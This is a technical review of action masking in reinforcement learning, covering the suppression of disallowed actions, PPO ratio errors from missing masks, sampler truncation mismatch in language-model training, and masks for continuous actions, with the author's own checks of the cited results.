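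Reboul and colleagues object that an agent trained with penalties needs many attempts to learn whether an action is permitted, when one could be enough. They calculate how much better an ideal learner could do. In their model, each attempt reveals the action's exact score, and the sign of the score determines whether the action is permitted. The score is a linear function of d known features, so the score of one action can reveal whether others are permitted. A learner that avoids every mistake it could foresee makes at most d mistakes, regardless of the number of states, and each mistake loses at most one episode's reward.

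The order in which the agent tests actions also matters. In one example, the agent starts in front of many doors. One leads to the best possible return, some lead into a corridor with almost as much return, and the rest end the episode. The last room of the corridor has equivalent doors, so the agent can test one there after it has collected most of its reward. An optimistic learner never does this because it assumes that every untried door is the best one. It keeps testing doors at the start, where a mistake loses the whole episode's reward. A learner that plans its exploration takes the corridor first. A fixed penalty doesn't give PPO a memory of past attempts or a way to plan its exploration.

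### How training without a mask suppresses useful actions

Without a mask, an agent can also learn to avoid an action in states where it needs that action. Zabounidis and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that ends at a staircase. The action "descend" does nothing until the agent reaches the stairs, so each attempt in the corridor wastes a step, and training lowers the action's probability. Because the network uses the same weights in every state, the probability also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet seen. When the agent gets there, it hardly ever tries to descend.

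Their Theorem 1 describes this for a policy with linear logits. The logit of action a in state s is φ(s)·w_a, where φ(s) is a list of features of the state and w_a is a list of weights for the action. In a deep network, φ(s) corresponds to the output of the last hidden layer. There are n actions, all equally probable at first. The state s* is one that the agent has not visited, and a is allowed there but disallowed in every state visited so far. The theorem has two conditions:

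- (i) In every visited state, a is worth less than the best allowed action by some margin.
- (ii) The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that φ(s*) · E[π(a | s) · |A(s, a)| · φ(s)] is positive. A is the advantage, and the expectation runs over visited states.

Each update then lowers the logit of a at s* by the quantity in condition (ii) times the learning rate. If K is the sum of these decreases up to the first visit to s*, then

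π(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K) / n

The proof uses the fact that the updates to all n logits sum to zero, so if the logit of action a falls by K, the others must rise by K in total. Because the exponential function is convex, the sum of the exponentials in the softmax can't drop below its starting value, so the probability of a falls by at least a factor of e^K. With 43 actions, the starting probability is 1/43, or 0.023, and the bound reaches 0.0001 when K is about 5.5.

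An entropy bonus limits the damage because it rewards the policy for keeping some probability on unlikely actions. If the bonus has weight β and the largest reward is r_max, the theorem bounds the final probability between exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))) and exp(−K)/n, where K now converges to a finite total. A stronger bonus protects rare actions better but slows learning. A mask avoids this trade-off because the agent never tries the action where it is disallowed, so training in those states doesn't lower its logit.

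*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training lowers the logit of an allowed action that turned out badly but not the logit of a disallowed one, so the network can end up scoring a useless disallowed action above an allowed one that was only disappointing. This doesn't affect behaviour while the mask is on.

### Checking the theorem (author's working)

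Condition (i) is too weak for the proof. It compares the disallowed action with the best allowed one, but a policy gradient lowers an action's logit only if the action is worse than the policy's average. The proof links the two comparisons with an inequality that points the wrong way. For example, suppose a disallowed action is worth 0.5 and has probability 0.01, one allowed action is worth 1 and has probability 0.01, and another is worth 0 and has probability 0.98. The average is 0.015, so the update raises the disallowed action's logit even though condition (i) holds. The theorem needs the stronger condition that the disallowed action has a negative advantage in the visited states. This is plausible once the policy mostly picks good actions, but it can fail early in training, when doing nothing may be better than the average move.

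The bound is also exponential in K, not in the number of updates, although Zabounidis and colleagues describe suppression as growing exponentially with training steps. Each update adds to K in proportion to the action's current probability in the visited states, so suppression slows as the action becomes less likely. Suppose all states share one feature vector of length 1, the learning rate is 1 and the disallowed action's advantage stays at −1. With 43 actions, K then takes roughly 10,000 updates or more to reach 5.5, compared with about 240 at its initial pace. PPO implementations usually rescale their gradients, so real networks may follow a different curve.

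The minimum probability that the entropy bonus guarantees offers little protection in practice. With a largest reward of 1 and the settings used for the recurrent network in the experiments below (β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99), that minimum is exp(−10,000), which is effectively zero. Guaranteeing a probability of 0.0001 would require β of about 11. The proof also assumes that the bonus applies at s* itself, but before the agent first visits s*, the bonus can affect the policy there only through the shared weights.

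### Suppression in Craftax and MiniHack

The experiments are more convincing evidence of the effect than the theorem. Zabounidis and colleagues use Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and descends through nine floors. The agent has 43 actions, but typically only 5 to 8 are allowed at a time. "Descend" is allowed only on a ladder leading down, and only after the agent has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. The other two environments are Craftax-Classic, which has one floor and 17 actions, and MiniHack Corridor-5, where the agent has 11 actions and must open doors to reach a staircase.

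The experiments compare four training conditions: with a mask, without one, and with a mask plus either of two extra losses that teach the network to predict the mask for later use. They test each condition on a simple feedforward network, a recurrent network with memory, and a hybrid of a transformer layer and five state-space layers. All use PPO with four seeds. Training lasts a billion steps in the two Craftax games and 200 million in MiniHack.

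In Craftax, a disallowed action does nothing and carries no penalty. This convention wastes steps, and *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) gives another reason to use a mask instead. The agent in that paper disconnects power lines. If the program turns every attempt to disconnect a dead line into "do nothing", the agent can confuse such attempts with a deliberate decision to wait.

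Without a mask, the probability of choosing "descend" in states that allow it fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In MiniHack, also without a mask, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. Zabounidis and colleagues also report that unmasked agents in Craftax chose an allowed action in fewer than 15 percent of steps early on. This is weaker evidence of suppression, because an agent choosing at random among the 43 actions would pick an allowed one in about 12 to 19 percent of steps.

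The agents do recover. Once they reach staircases often enough, they learn what "descend" is for. Its probability stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, but that is only about a tenth of the whole run, which may help explain why the final returns differ so little:

| Network | Craftax, masked | Craftax, unmasked | Classic, masked | Classic, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 30.4 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
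| Recurrent | 38.3 | 36.7 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.6 | 43.9 | 18.9 | 19.2 |

The mask improves the Craftax return by 13 percent for the feedforward network and by about 4 percent for the recurrent and hybrid networks. For the hybrid, the difference is 1.7 points, and the masked runs have a standard deviation of 1.3. The choice of network affects the return far more than the mask does. Without a mask, the hybrid scores 17 points higher than the feedforward network. In MiniHack, masked and unmasked agents all end near the maximum return of 1, but the masked ones learn faster. The recurrent network reaches a return of 1 after 16 percent of its training with the mask and after 29 percent without it.

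These gaps are much smaller than those in µRTS, where most unmasked agents learned nothing useful. The unmasked Craftax agent trained for 2,000 times as many steps as the µRTS agents, and about one action in seven was allowed, compared with one cell in 288 on the largest µRTS map. Both differences would make a mask less important, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

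### When fewer actions lower the return

Masking an action in every state is the same as deleting it from the action space. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) studied such deletions in several video games and found that they can help or hurt.

In the shooter game Doom, the smallest set of buttons let the agent move forward, turn left and, in fights, attack. Larger sets added turning right, moving backward and stepping sideways. In the two harder scenarios, collecting medical kits in a maze and fighting enemies, agents with more buttons did better. An agent that can only turn left can still face right, but it takes longer. If a quarter-turn to the right takes 9 steps, turning left to face the same way takes 27. With γ = 0.99, the extra steps reduce the discounted value of a reward of 1 at the end of the turn from 0.91 to 0.76, and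 more training can't recover that loss.

A restriction can also hurt performance without removing anything useful. In the Atari racing game Enduro, agents did worse with only the nine actions the game needs than with all 18, even though the other nine are duplicates. The best achievable score is the same with either list, so the difference must come from learning. One possible reason is that duplicates change how often an untrained agent makes each move. In the platform game Obstacle Tower, by contrast, agents learned faster without the option to move backward, presumably because random backward steps undo forward ones.

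Kanervisto and colleagues also tested ordinary state-dependent masks on four small tasks in the strategy game StarCraft II. Without a mask, choosing an unavailable action had no effect. The mask was crucial for learning to produce soldiers and clearly helped with gathering minerals and gas. It made no difference to collecting scattered mineral shards or fighting a small enemy army. Removing unneeded actions as well as masking further improved results on the first two tasks but not the other two.

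They recommend starting with only the necessary actions and adding others back once the agent can learn the task. Their Doom results support adding actions back, but the results come from separate agents with different sets of buttons, not from one agent that gained buttons during training.

Masked agents also do worse than unmasked ones in some newer results. This happened on the 4×4 map in Hou and colleagues' study and with the hybrid network in Craftax-Classic, which scored 18.9 with the mask and 19.2 without it. This gap is small but larger than the spread between runs. Zabounidis and colleagues define a disallowed action as one that is always worse than some allowed action, so their mask should not lower the best achievable return. As in Enduro, the lower score more likely comes from how the agent learned than from the actions the mask removed.

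## What happens when sampling and updating use different distributions

For every recorded action, PPO's update uses the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one:

r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

With a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once r rises above 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once r falls below 0.8.

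If the agent sampled an action under a mask, both the old and new probabilities of that action must be computed with the same mask. SB3 Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.ppo_mask.ppo_mask*, part of an add-on to the reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, saves the mask alongside the state, the action and its log-probability, and gives it to the network again on every pass over the data. According to a comment in the code, the ratio of the two probabilities should be one at the first iteration, because the weights haven't changed yet. Programmers can use this as a quick test, although it misses one of the errors below.

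### Ratios with a missing mask (author's working)

The unmasked probability of an allowed action is its masked probability times Z(s), the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to allowed actions. If Z(s) is 0.25 and the program divides an unmasked new probability by a masked old one, the ratio is 0.25 even before the policy has changed.

Actions that turned out badly now produce no gradient, because their ratio is already below 0.8. Actions that turned out well still produce one, at a quarter of its normal size, until r reaches 1.2. By then the unmasked probability has grown 4.8-fold. If Z(s) stays at 0.25, the masked probability has also grown 4.8-fold, although the clip is meant to limit its increase to 20 percent.

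If only the new probability is masked, the ratio starts at 4. Good actions then have no effect on the update, and bad ones have four times their normal effect.

Both errors also distort the estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. SB3 Contrib's code computes this estimate as the average of (r − 1) − ln r and can end a round of updates early if it exceeds 1.5 times a chosen target. A ratio r of 0.25 gives an estimate of 0.64. The code checks the estimate before changing the weights, so with a target of 0.05 it would end every round without updating them. By default there is no target, so training would continue with the wrong ratios.

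Leaving the mask off both probabilities still gives a ratio r of one at the start, so the first-iteration test doesn't reveal the error. After that, r equals the correct ratio times Z_new/Z_old, where Z(s) is the total probability the unmasked policy gives to allowed actions. If Z(s) rises from 0.25 to 0.30 and the odds between allowed actions stay the same, r reaches the clip limit at 1.2 even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. If Z(s) falls from 0.25 to 0.20 while an action's masked probability rises from 0.4 to 0.5, r is exactly one even though the agent picks that action 25 percent more often. The clip limits changes in the unmasked policy, but the agent samples its actions from the masked policy.

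### Naive masking in µRTS

Huang and Ontañón tested naive masking on the same harvesting task and maps as correct masking, again with four seeds:

| Map | Share of training to solve, correct | Share of training to solve, naive | Return, correct | Return, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 8.67% | 11.74% | 40 | 59.61 |
| 10×10 | 11.13% | 13.97% | 40 | 40 |
| 16×16 | 11.47% | 30.59% | 40 | 40 |
| 24×24 | 18.38% | 49.14% | 40 | 38.5 |

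Agents trained with naive masking learned more slowly than those trained with standard masking on every map, and the gap widened as the maps grew. Both kinds of agent found their first reward after 0.05 to 0.10 percent of training, so exploration doesn't explain the gap. The naive agents' final returns were nearly as good or better. On the smallest map, only the naive agent learned to cross to the other side and harvest the resources there, and Huang and Ontañón don't explain why.

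They also report a much higher KL divergence between successive policies than in any of their other experiments, and warn that such large changes could hurt performance on harder tasks. Whether the policy really changed that much depends on which probabilities they used to calculate the divergence. They specify that the gradient comes from the unmasked policy, but not whether the old probability in PPO's ratio was masked. If it was, part of the divergence is an artefact of dividing an unmasked probability by a masked one. If it wasn't, the divergence may include changes in Z(s), which don't affect how the agent plays.

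Changes in Z(s) could also explain the slow learning on large maps. An untrained network gives usable units about 1/8 of the probability on the smallest map and 1/288 on the largest. With unmasked probabilities in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio, each round can raise Z(s) by about 20 percent before clipping takes effect. By the author's calculation, raising Z(s) from these values to nearly 1 takes about 11 rounds on the smallest map and 31 on the largest. These counts are rough because the clip is not a hard limit and the mask also covers attack targets.

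Hou and colleagues' results suggest the opposite on the largest map, where their composite version, which has the same gradient as naive masking, did best. With four runs per setting in each study, the evidence that naive masking lowers the final return in µRTS is weak. The evidence that it slows learning is stronger, at least in Huang and Ontañón's program.

### Actions with several components

The µRTS agent's action has eight components. On the largest map, they have more than three billion possible combinations, so Huang and Ontañón's network outputs separate logits for each component, fewer than 1,200 in total, rather than one logit for each combination. The program samples the components independently and adds their log-probabilities.

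PPO's ratio is therefore the product of the components' ratios, so their errors multiply. If the allowed choices have a total probability of 0.25 in one component and 0.5 in another, and the program omits both masks when it computes the new probability, the ratio starts at 0.125 instead of 1. Omitting only one mask still makes the ratio wrong for the whole action.

Independent masks also can't express a rule such as one worker being allowed to move north while another is not. To enforce it, the program has to choose the worker first and then look up the direction mask for that worker. It must store the direction mask too, because that mask depends on which worker was chosen.

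### Infinities, lost masks and evaluation

Replacing blocked logits with −10⁸ or with minus infinity gives the same probabilities as long as some action is allowed, but the choice can affect the entropy calculation. Entropy is the sum of −p · ln p over the actions. A blocked action adds zero to this sum when its logit is −10⁸, but minus infinity makes the term zero times infinity, which is undefined and turns the whole loss into an invalid number. Code that uses minus infinity therefore has to leave blocked actions out of the sum explicitly. Using −10⁸ can cause the same problem in the standard 16-bit half-precision format, which only reaches about −65,500 and rounds anything far below that to minus infinity.

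Masking with a finite number can also hide errors. In a state where every action is blocked, all the logits equal −10⁸, so the old and new probabilities are the same constant, the ratio is one, and the first-iteration test passes. If the program instead applies a later mask that blocks the recorded action, the ratio is zero and the error shows up in the KL estimate. By the author's calculation, one such action in a minibatch of 64 raises the average estimate above 1.5 million.

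A program can also alter the mask before it reaches the network. The forum post *Can't get action masking to work with PPO agent from tf-agents?* describes a TF-Agents PPO agent that picked only legal actions until the first round of training and illegal ones afterwards. The data are graphs of different sizes, and the mask blocks the unused positions at the end of the list. After training, the first positions were also blocked, and some in the middle had ordinary logits. Nobody on the page identifies the cause.

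One plausible explanation is that the program normalized the mask together with the observation. This normalization subtracts a running mean from each input, and Huang and Ontañón list it among the standard details of PPO implementations. Mask positions that are always 1 or always 0 would become zero and count as blocked, while positions that vary between graphs would become nonzero and count as allowed.

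The mask can also be omitted by mistake during evaluation. The documentation for SB3 Contrib's *Maskable PPO* warns users to replace the library's ordinary evaluation functions with versions that support masks. The prediction function runs without a mask if the caller doesn't supply one, whereas training raises an error if masking is on and the environment provides no mask. A user who forgets the special evaluation function therefore gets plausible scores for a policy running without its mask, and may use them to decide which version of the network to keep. The library's debugging tool for custom environments also ignores the mask and tries random actions from the full list.

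### Truncated sampling in language models

Sampling from a language model with top-k or top-p but computing the update over the whole vocabulary is naive masking. The kept tokens form the mask, and Z(s) is the total probability the model gives them. Truncating during training keeps extremely improbable tokens from being sampled and then used as optimization targets, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*. To correct the mismatch, DeepSeek stores the mask and reapplies it during the update, as SB3 Contrib does for games.

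*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) works out what happens without that remedy. It studies models that answer maths problems and receive a reward when a program confirms the answer. The model writes eight responses to each problem, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the eight.

Although these advantages sum to zero, the extra term in naive masking, (V(s) − b(s)) · ∇ log Z(s), does not cancel, because the loss averages over tokens and the responses differ in length. If a correct response has 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.5, and a failed one has 300 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, the average advantage over all 400 tokens is −0.25. Wang and colleagues call this average the net advantage. It multiplies the difference between the truncated and full distributions, which is ∇ log Z(s) when the logits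 are the weights.

A negative net advantage moves probability from the kept tokens to the discarded ones and raises the model's entropy, while a positive one lowers the entropy. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds, for small steps and on average, for every sampler that favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, including top-k and top-p.

The sign of the net advantage can depend on how the program treats responses that reach the length limit before giving an answer. If it counts them as failures, long responses fail more often and the net advantage is negative. If it includes them as zeros in the group average but leaves them out of the loss, the net advantage in these experiments is positive. In a model with 2 billion parameters, entropy rose by 0.0119 nats (the natural-log unit of entropy) per step under the first rule and fell by 0.0094 under the second.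 Without truncation, it changed by about 0.001 or less under either rule.

### Why the ratio doesn't repair truncation

The usual correction for data from a different distribution is an importance ratio, which weights each sample by its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. For a kept token, that weight is Z(s), the same number that made PPO's ratio wrong in the example with 0.25. Z(s) averages 0.99 in Wang and colleagues' runs, so no ratio reaches the clipping threshold and the error is easy to miss.

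Multiplying every update in a state by 0.99 leaves the drift almost unchanged. With the exact ratio, 98 percent of the difference between the two rules for over-length responses remained. Running four clipped updates on each batch made that difference seven times larger. Wang and colleagues prove that no other nonzero weighting of the sampled tokens can remove the drift in the logits either. *Stale but Stable* notes that the sampler gives zero probability to tokens that the trained policy might still choose. Yang and colleagues see the same gap in the data in naive masking.

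Some software hides the mismatch completely. By default, the text-generation program vLLM returns log-probabilities from before truncation. Using them in the denominator makes the probability ratio equal one, just as leaving the mask out of both the numerator and the denominator does in a game.

Rescaling the model's probabilities over the kept tokens, as a mask does, reduced the difference between the rules to about 4 percent of its original size, with the opposite sign. In a model with 9 billion parameters, accuracy on held-out maths problems fell from 78.7 percent to 75.3 percent after ten uncorrected steps. With rescaling, it rose to 84.2 percent, close to the 84.0 percent reached without truncation. These are averages over four runs. The starting model had already trained for 20 steps with the uncorrected rule, so some of the gain may be recovery from earlier damage.

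The smaller model failed more severely in longer runs. Its average accuracy dropped from about 46 percent to zero within 50 steps without a correction, but reached about 69 percent after 100 steps with rescaling. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from another family, drifted in the same directions, but its entropy responded only about an eighth as strongly.

Nothing comparable happened in µRTS, probably because the rules of the game determine that mask. The agent can't take a disallowed action, whatever its logit. A top-k mask depends on the model's ranking, so discarded tokens that gain enough probability enter the top k and the model starts to generate them. Drift away from the kept tokens also reinforces itself, because each update gets stronger as the model gives more probability to discarded tokens. Top-p limits this because it never discards more than 1 − p of the probability.

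### How training software handles truncation

Wang and colleagues surveyed 19 training programs. Most sample from the full vocabulary by default, so the error appears only if a user turns truncation on. Prime-rl and the asynchronous trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library store and reapply the mask automatically, but slime does so only for top-p. Torchtitan does not run with top-p below one. ROLL truncates by default, with top-p at 0.7 and top-k at 50, and does not correct the error.

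Of 55 published training reports and recipes that disclose their sampler, 7 had an uncorrected mismatch. Five involved truncation, and two used a sampling temperature that the update didn't apply. Most technical reports on large models don't disclose the sampler, so this rate is weak evidence about commercial training.

NeMo-RL recomputes the set of kept tokens during the update instead of storing it. Wang and colleagues did the same and found that about 0.06 percent of sampled tokens fell outside the recomputed set, because the sampling and training programs round numbers differently. They added those tokens back. Storing the original mask avoids this problem and also works for updates made after the weights have changed.

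Even without truncation, the two programs can give the same token different probabilities (Killian, 2026, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*). Every token remains possible in this case, so an exact importance ratio would remove the drift. But developers usually cap the ratio, for instance at 2, to avoid extreme weights. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the cap reintroduces part of the drift for rare tokens.

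Score centering is an alternative that subtracts the sampler's average gradient from each token's gradient, so that a constant advantage has no effect on average. Under truncation, this is mathematically the same as rescaling the probabilities over the kept tokens. But *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) reports that score centering can perform worse on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown and some maths tasks when the sampler's weights lag further behind the trained model's.

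Reapplying a mask doesn't correct for an out-of-date sampler either, because the probabilities of the kept tokens have changed too. PPO's ratio is designed to correct for that change. In a small simulation by Wang and colleagues, clipped ratios removed the drift caused by samplers up to 32 steps out of date but left most of the drift caused by truncation. A program that truncates and reuses old data therefore needs both the stored mask and the ratio, with masked probabilities in the ratio's numerator and denominator.

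## Masks for continuous actions

A continuous action is a vector of real numbers, such as the thrust of each rotor on a drone or the torque at each joint of a walking robot. There are infinitely many such vectors, so a mask cannot list a zero or a one for every action. A designer could round each number to a few fixed levels, but ten levels for each of six joints already give a million actions, and Stolz and colleagues warn in *Excluding the Irrelevant* that rounding may rule out the best policy.

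For continuous actions, a policy usually replaces the softmax with a normal distribution for each component of the action, and the policy network outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ. The policy is then a probability density, which gives nonzero probability to ranges of values but not to any exact value. The mask becomes a region of allowed actions that can change from state to state, and masking restricts the density to that region.

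### The restricted density and its gradient

As with discrete actions, the masked policy is π(a | s) / Z(s) inside the allowed region and zero outside, but Z(s) is now an integral instead of a sum:

Z(s) = ∫ π(ã | s) dã, taken over the allowed region

The gradient for an allowed action is still ∇ log π(a | s) − ∇ log Z(s), and the second term can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1, and the mask allows only actions between 1 and 2. The agent draws 1.2 and does well. By the author's calculation, the gradient of log π with respect to μ is 1.2, so an update that ignores Z(s) raises μ. But the gradient of log Z(s) is 1.38, so the correct gradient is −0.18 and μ should fall. Raising μ would shift the masked policy toward 2, away from the action that worked.

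*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) gives an exact formula for Z(s) when the policy draws each component of the action independently and the allowed region is a box, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each component. Z(s) is then the product of Fᵢ(uᵢ) − Fᵢ(lᵢ) over all components, where Fᵢ(x) is the probability that component i falls below x. For normal distributions, the entropy also has a formula.

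If the limit on one component depends on another, the integral generally has no formula. Random sampling can estimate it but needs many samples, and the computation needed for standard numerical integration grows exponentially with the number of components. Both methods also make it hard to compute the derivative of Z(s), which the update requires.

### The ray, generator and distributional masks

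The three masks in *Excluding the Irrelevant* all need a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A car that may swerve left or right around an obstacle but not drive straight on has two separate regions, so none of them applies directly. Stolz and colleagues describe most regions as zonotopes. A zonotope contains every point that can be reached from its centre by adding a fixed list of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. In the plane, three generators typically give a hexagon.

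The ray mask draws an action a from the unmasked policy and moves it along a straight line through the centre of the allowed region:

executed action = c + (d_allowed / d_all) · (a − c)

Here d_allowed and d_all are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the allowed region and to the edge of the full action space. If the full range is −1 to 1 and the allowed range is 0 to 0.5, the mask maps 1 to 0.5 and −1 to 0. It also maps 0.4 to 0.3, although 0.4 is already allowed. Unlike the restricted density, the ray mask changes the relative likelihoods of allowed actions.

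The ray mask maps each action a in the full space to a different action in the allowed region. The density of the executed action is therefore the density of a times a factor for how much the mapping stretches or shrinks space at that point. This factor doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it disappears from the gradient, and training can use ∇ log π(a | s) unchanged. By the same reasoning, the factor should also cancel in PPO's ratio, so the ray mask should avoid the Z(s) errors of naive masking. It doesn't cancel in the entropy bonus, because the weights determine how often the agent draws actions from the parts of the space that shrink most.

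With the generator mask, the network chooses the multipliers of the generators instead of the action itself. If G is the matrix of generators and z the vector of multipliers, the executed action is c + Gz. A normal distribution over z with mean μ and covariance Σ gives a normal distribution over actions, with mean c + Gμ and covariance GΣGᵀ. The gradient with respect to μ is

Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(executed action − c − Gμ)

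The generators usually outnumber the action components, so different multipliers can produce the same action. With the generators (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), the multipliers (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give a displacement of (1, 0) from the centre. The formula uses the probability density of the action, which accounts for every set of multipliers that produces it. If G is square and invertible, the gradient reduces to the ordinary one for z.

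These two gradients are only approximate in practice because their formulas don't account for clipping. A normal distribution has no bounds, so some samples fall outside the mapping's input box, and the mapping could send them outside the allowed region. The program therefore has to clip them before mapping them.

The distributional mask samples from the restricted density. Starting from an allowed point, the program picks a random direction, draws a new point along that line, and repeats this N³ times for an action with N components, so two components take 8 steps and six take 216. Stolz and colleagues derive the correct gradient but can't compute ∇ log Z(s) for zonotopes. They therefore treat Z(s) as a constant and use ∇ log π, which makes their implementation a continuous form of naive masking.

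### Results on four control tasks

Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO on four tasks, using ten random seeds per setting and tuning the training settings separately for each method and task. In Seeker, an agent must reach a goal on a plane while avoiding a round obstacle. In two quadrotor tasks, one with two action components and one with four, the agent must hold a drone steady. In Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot with six joints learns to walk.

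For the quadrotors, the program starts from a set of safe states in which some action can always keep the drone inside the set, whatever the disturbance. At each step, it searches for the largest zonotope of actions that keeps every possible next state in that set. It fixes the directions of the zonotope's generators in advance and optimizes their lengths and the centre. In Seeker, the program draws a line that touches the obstacle at its nearest point and blocks every move across that line, including some harmless moves past the obstacle's side. In Walker2D, the squares of the six action values may sum to at most 1 in every state, which represents a battery with limited power.

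The allowed region covers on average 70 percent of the action space in Seeker, 28 and 25 percent in the quadrotor tasks, and about 8 percent in Walker2D. The table gives the average return after training, with the hours per training run in brackets. "Replacement" is an override that swaps each disallowed action for a random allowed one.

| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
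|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | −71.0 (0.05) | −0.80 (1.0) | −1.00 (0.5) | 1.2 (0.35) |
| Replacement | −60.2 (0.8) | −0.25 (2.8) | −0.68 (1.8) | 235 (0.9) |
| Ray mask | −20.5 (0.9) | −0.26 (3.1) | −0.63 (2.0) | 1,942 (1.0) |
| Generator mask | 18.6 (0.7) | −0.25 (2.5) | −0.68 (1.5) | 1,444 (0.6) |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 (1.6) | −0.23 (4.1) | −0.66 (3.1) | not tested (about 60) |

In Seeker and the quadrotor tasks, masked agents started with higher rewards and needed fewer steps to learn. Without a mask, three of the ten runs on the 2D quadrotor never converged, and none of the agents on the 3D quadrotor learned a useful policy. But a masked run took about 16 to 36 times as long to compute as an unmasked one in Seeker and about 2 to 6 times as long in the quadrotor tasks, mostly because the program had to compute the allowed region at every step.

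Replacement did about as well as the masks on both quadrotors. The gain there seems to come from executing only allowed actions, and how the restriction enters the policy seems to matter little. In Seeker, replacement did much worse, partly because of how the agents were tested. The replacement agent often reached the goal during training, when it drew actions at random, but failed all ten published test runs, in which it always took its preferred action.

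Stolz and colleagues suggest, based on these three tasks, that masks work better than replacement when the allowed region isn't too small. Walker2D doesn't fit this pattern, since it has the smallest allowed region, yet agents using the ray mask earned eight times as much reward as those using replacement.

The unmasked score of 1.2 in Walker2D is a poor measure of learning because the episode ends as soon as the agent exceeds the power limit. Without the limit, ordinary PPO scored 2,178, slightly more than with the ray mask, but only 0.05 percent of its actions would have been within the limit. The ray mask therefore let the agent walk almost as well on much less power. The generator mask did worse, probably because the agent had to choose 36 multipliers for six joints. In early trials with 12 generators, the generator mask did better than the ray mask.

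### Estimating the allowed mass

In their 2025 follow-up, Stolz and colleagues test whether ignoring Z(s) hurts. They approximate the allowed region by the smallest box around it, by a large box inside it, or by a weighted average of the two estimates, and apply the exact formula for boxes. They run PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method whose objective includes an entropy bonus, on the 2D quadrotor and on two- and three-dimensional versions of Seeker with several obstacles.

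Agents that used the unmasked probabilities and entropy mostly failed to learn. On the quadrotor with PPO, box-shaped regions with the exact formula gave the highest return, while the same regions without Z(s) failed after some early progress. The one exception was on the same task with more general regions, where ignoring Z(s) worked slightly better than any of the approximations.

The 2024 distributional mask also ignored ∇ log Z(s), yet it had the best return on the 2D quadrotor. Tuning may explain the difference. The earlier experiments tuned PPO separately for each mask, whereas the follow-up tuned PPO and SAC without truncation and reused those settings. Naive masking may therefore need careful tuning to work reliably.

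The follow-up gives two reasons for the failures. First, the gradient can point in the wrong direction, as in the example with 1.2. Second, the agent often executes actions with a very low unmasked probability, which supposedly makes the gradient small. A small gradient is doubtful for a normal distribution, where the gradient of log π with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ², which grows in magnitude as the action becomes less likely.

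On 6,000 random test cases, the weighted average estimated Z(s) with the smallest typical error, but the outer box often led to higher returns. Stolz and colleagues suspect that very small values of Z(s) cause numerical instability, which the larger box reduces.

The follow-up also extends the method to regions made of separate boxes, but its entropy formula for them is wrong because it adds the entropies of the boxes without weighting each by its probability. For a uniform density over two intervals of length 2, the formula gives ln 8 instead of ln 4.

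### Clipping and projection

Most programs draw an action from the normal distribution and clip each component to its limits, instead of using a restricted density or a mapping. With limits of −1 and 1, draws of 1.1 and 3 both become 1. If μ = 0 and σ = 1, about 16 percent of the executed actions are exactly 1 and another 16 percent are exactly −1, whereas a restricted density has no such spikes at the limits.

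When a sampled action is clipped to the allowed range, the update normally uses the log-probability of the original sample. If the policy samples 3 and the agent executes 1, for example, the update uses the log-probability of 3. This doesn't bias the gradient, although it resembles naive masking. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that clipping can be treated as part of the environment, which receives 3 and responds as if it were 1. The update therefore uses the probability of the action the agent chose.

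Clipping sampled actions to the allowed range adds noise to the gradient estimate. If the upper limit is 1, draws of 1.1 and 3 earn the same return but change the policy's weights by different amounts, as Fujita and Maeda (2018) point out in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*. They replace both log-probabilities with the logarithm of the total probability above the limit, and prove that this keeps the gradient estimate unbiased and never increases its variance. Agents trained this way generally did better on simulated robots.

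Evaluating the normal density at the clipped action causes bias. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and an upper limit of 1, the gradient of the log density with respect to μ is 1 at the limit but averages 1.53 over all draws above it, by the author's calculation. The program would therefore underestimate how strongly the mean affects the chance of hitting the limit.

Projection extends clipping to regions of any convex shape by executing the nearest allowed action. Many disallowed actions can therefore lead to the same executed one, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They compare treating the projection as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy, and prove that both give identical updates for algorithms that sample actions from a stochastic policy and learn only state values.

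The two treatments differ for TD3, an off-policy algorithm whose policy network outputs a single action and is trained by following the slope of Q. If the policy includes the projection, training has to differentiate through it. Moving a disallowed action straight toward or away from the allowed region doesn't change the executed action, so the gradient in that direction is zero. If the projection belongs to the environment, an accurate Q is flat in the same direction, but an inaccurate one may still have a useful slope. In three of the four test tasks, the environment version clearly did better, and several runs of the policy version didn't converge.

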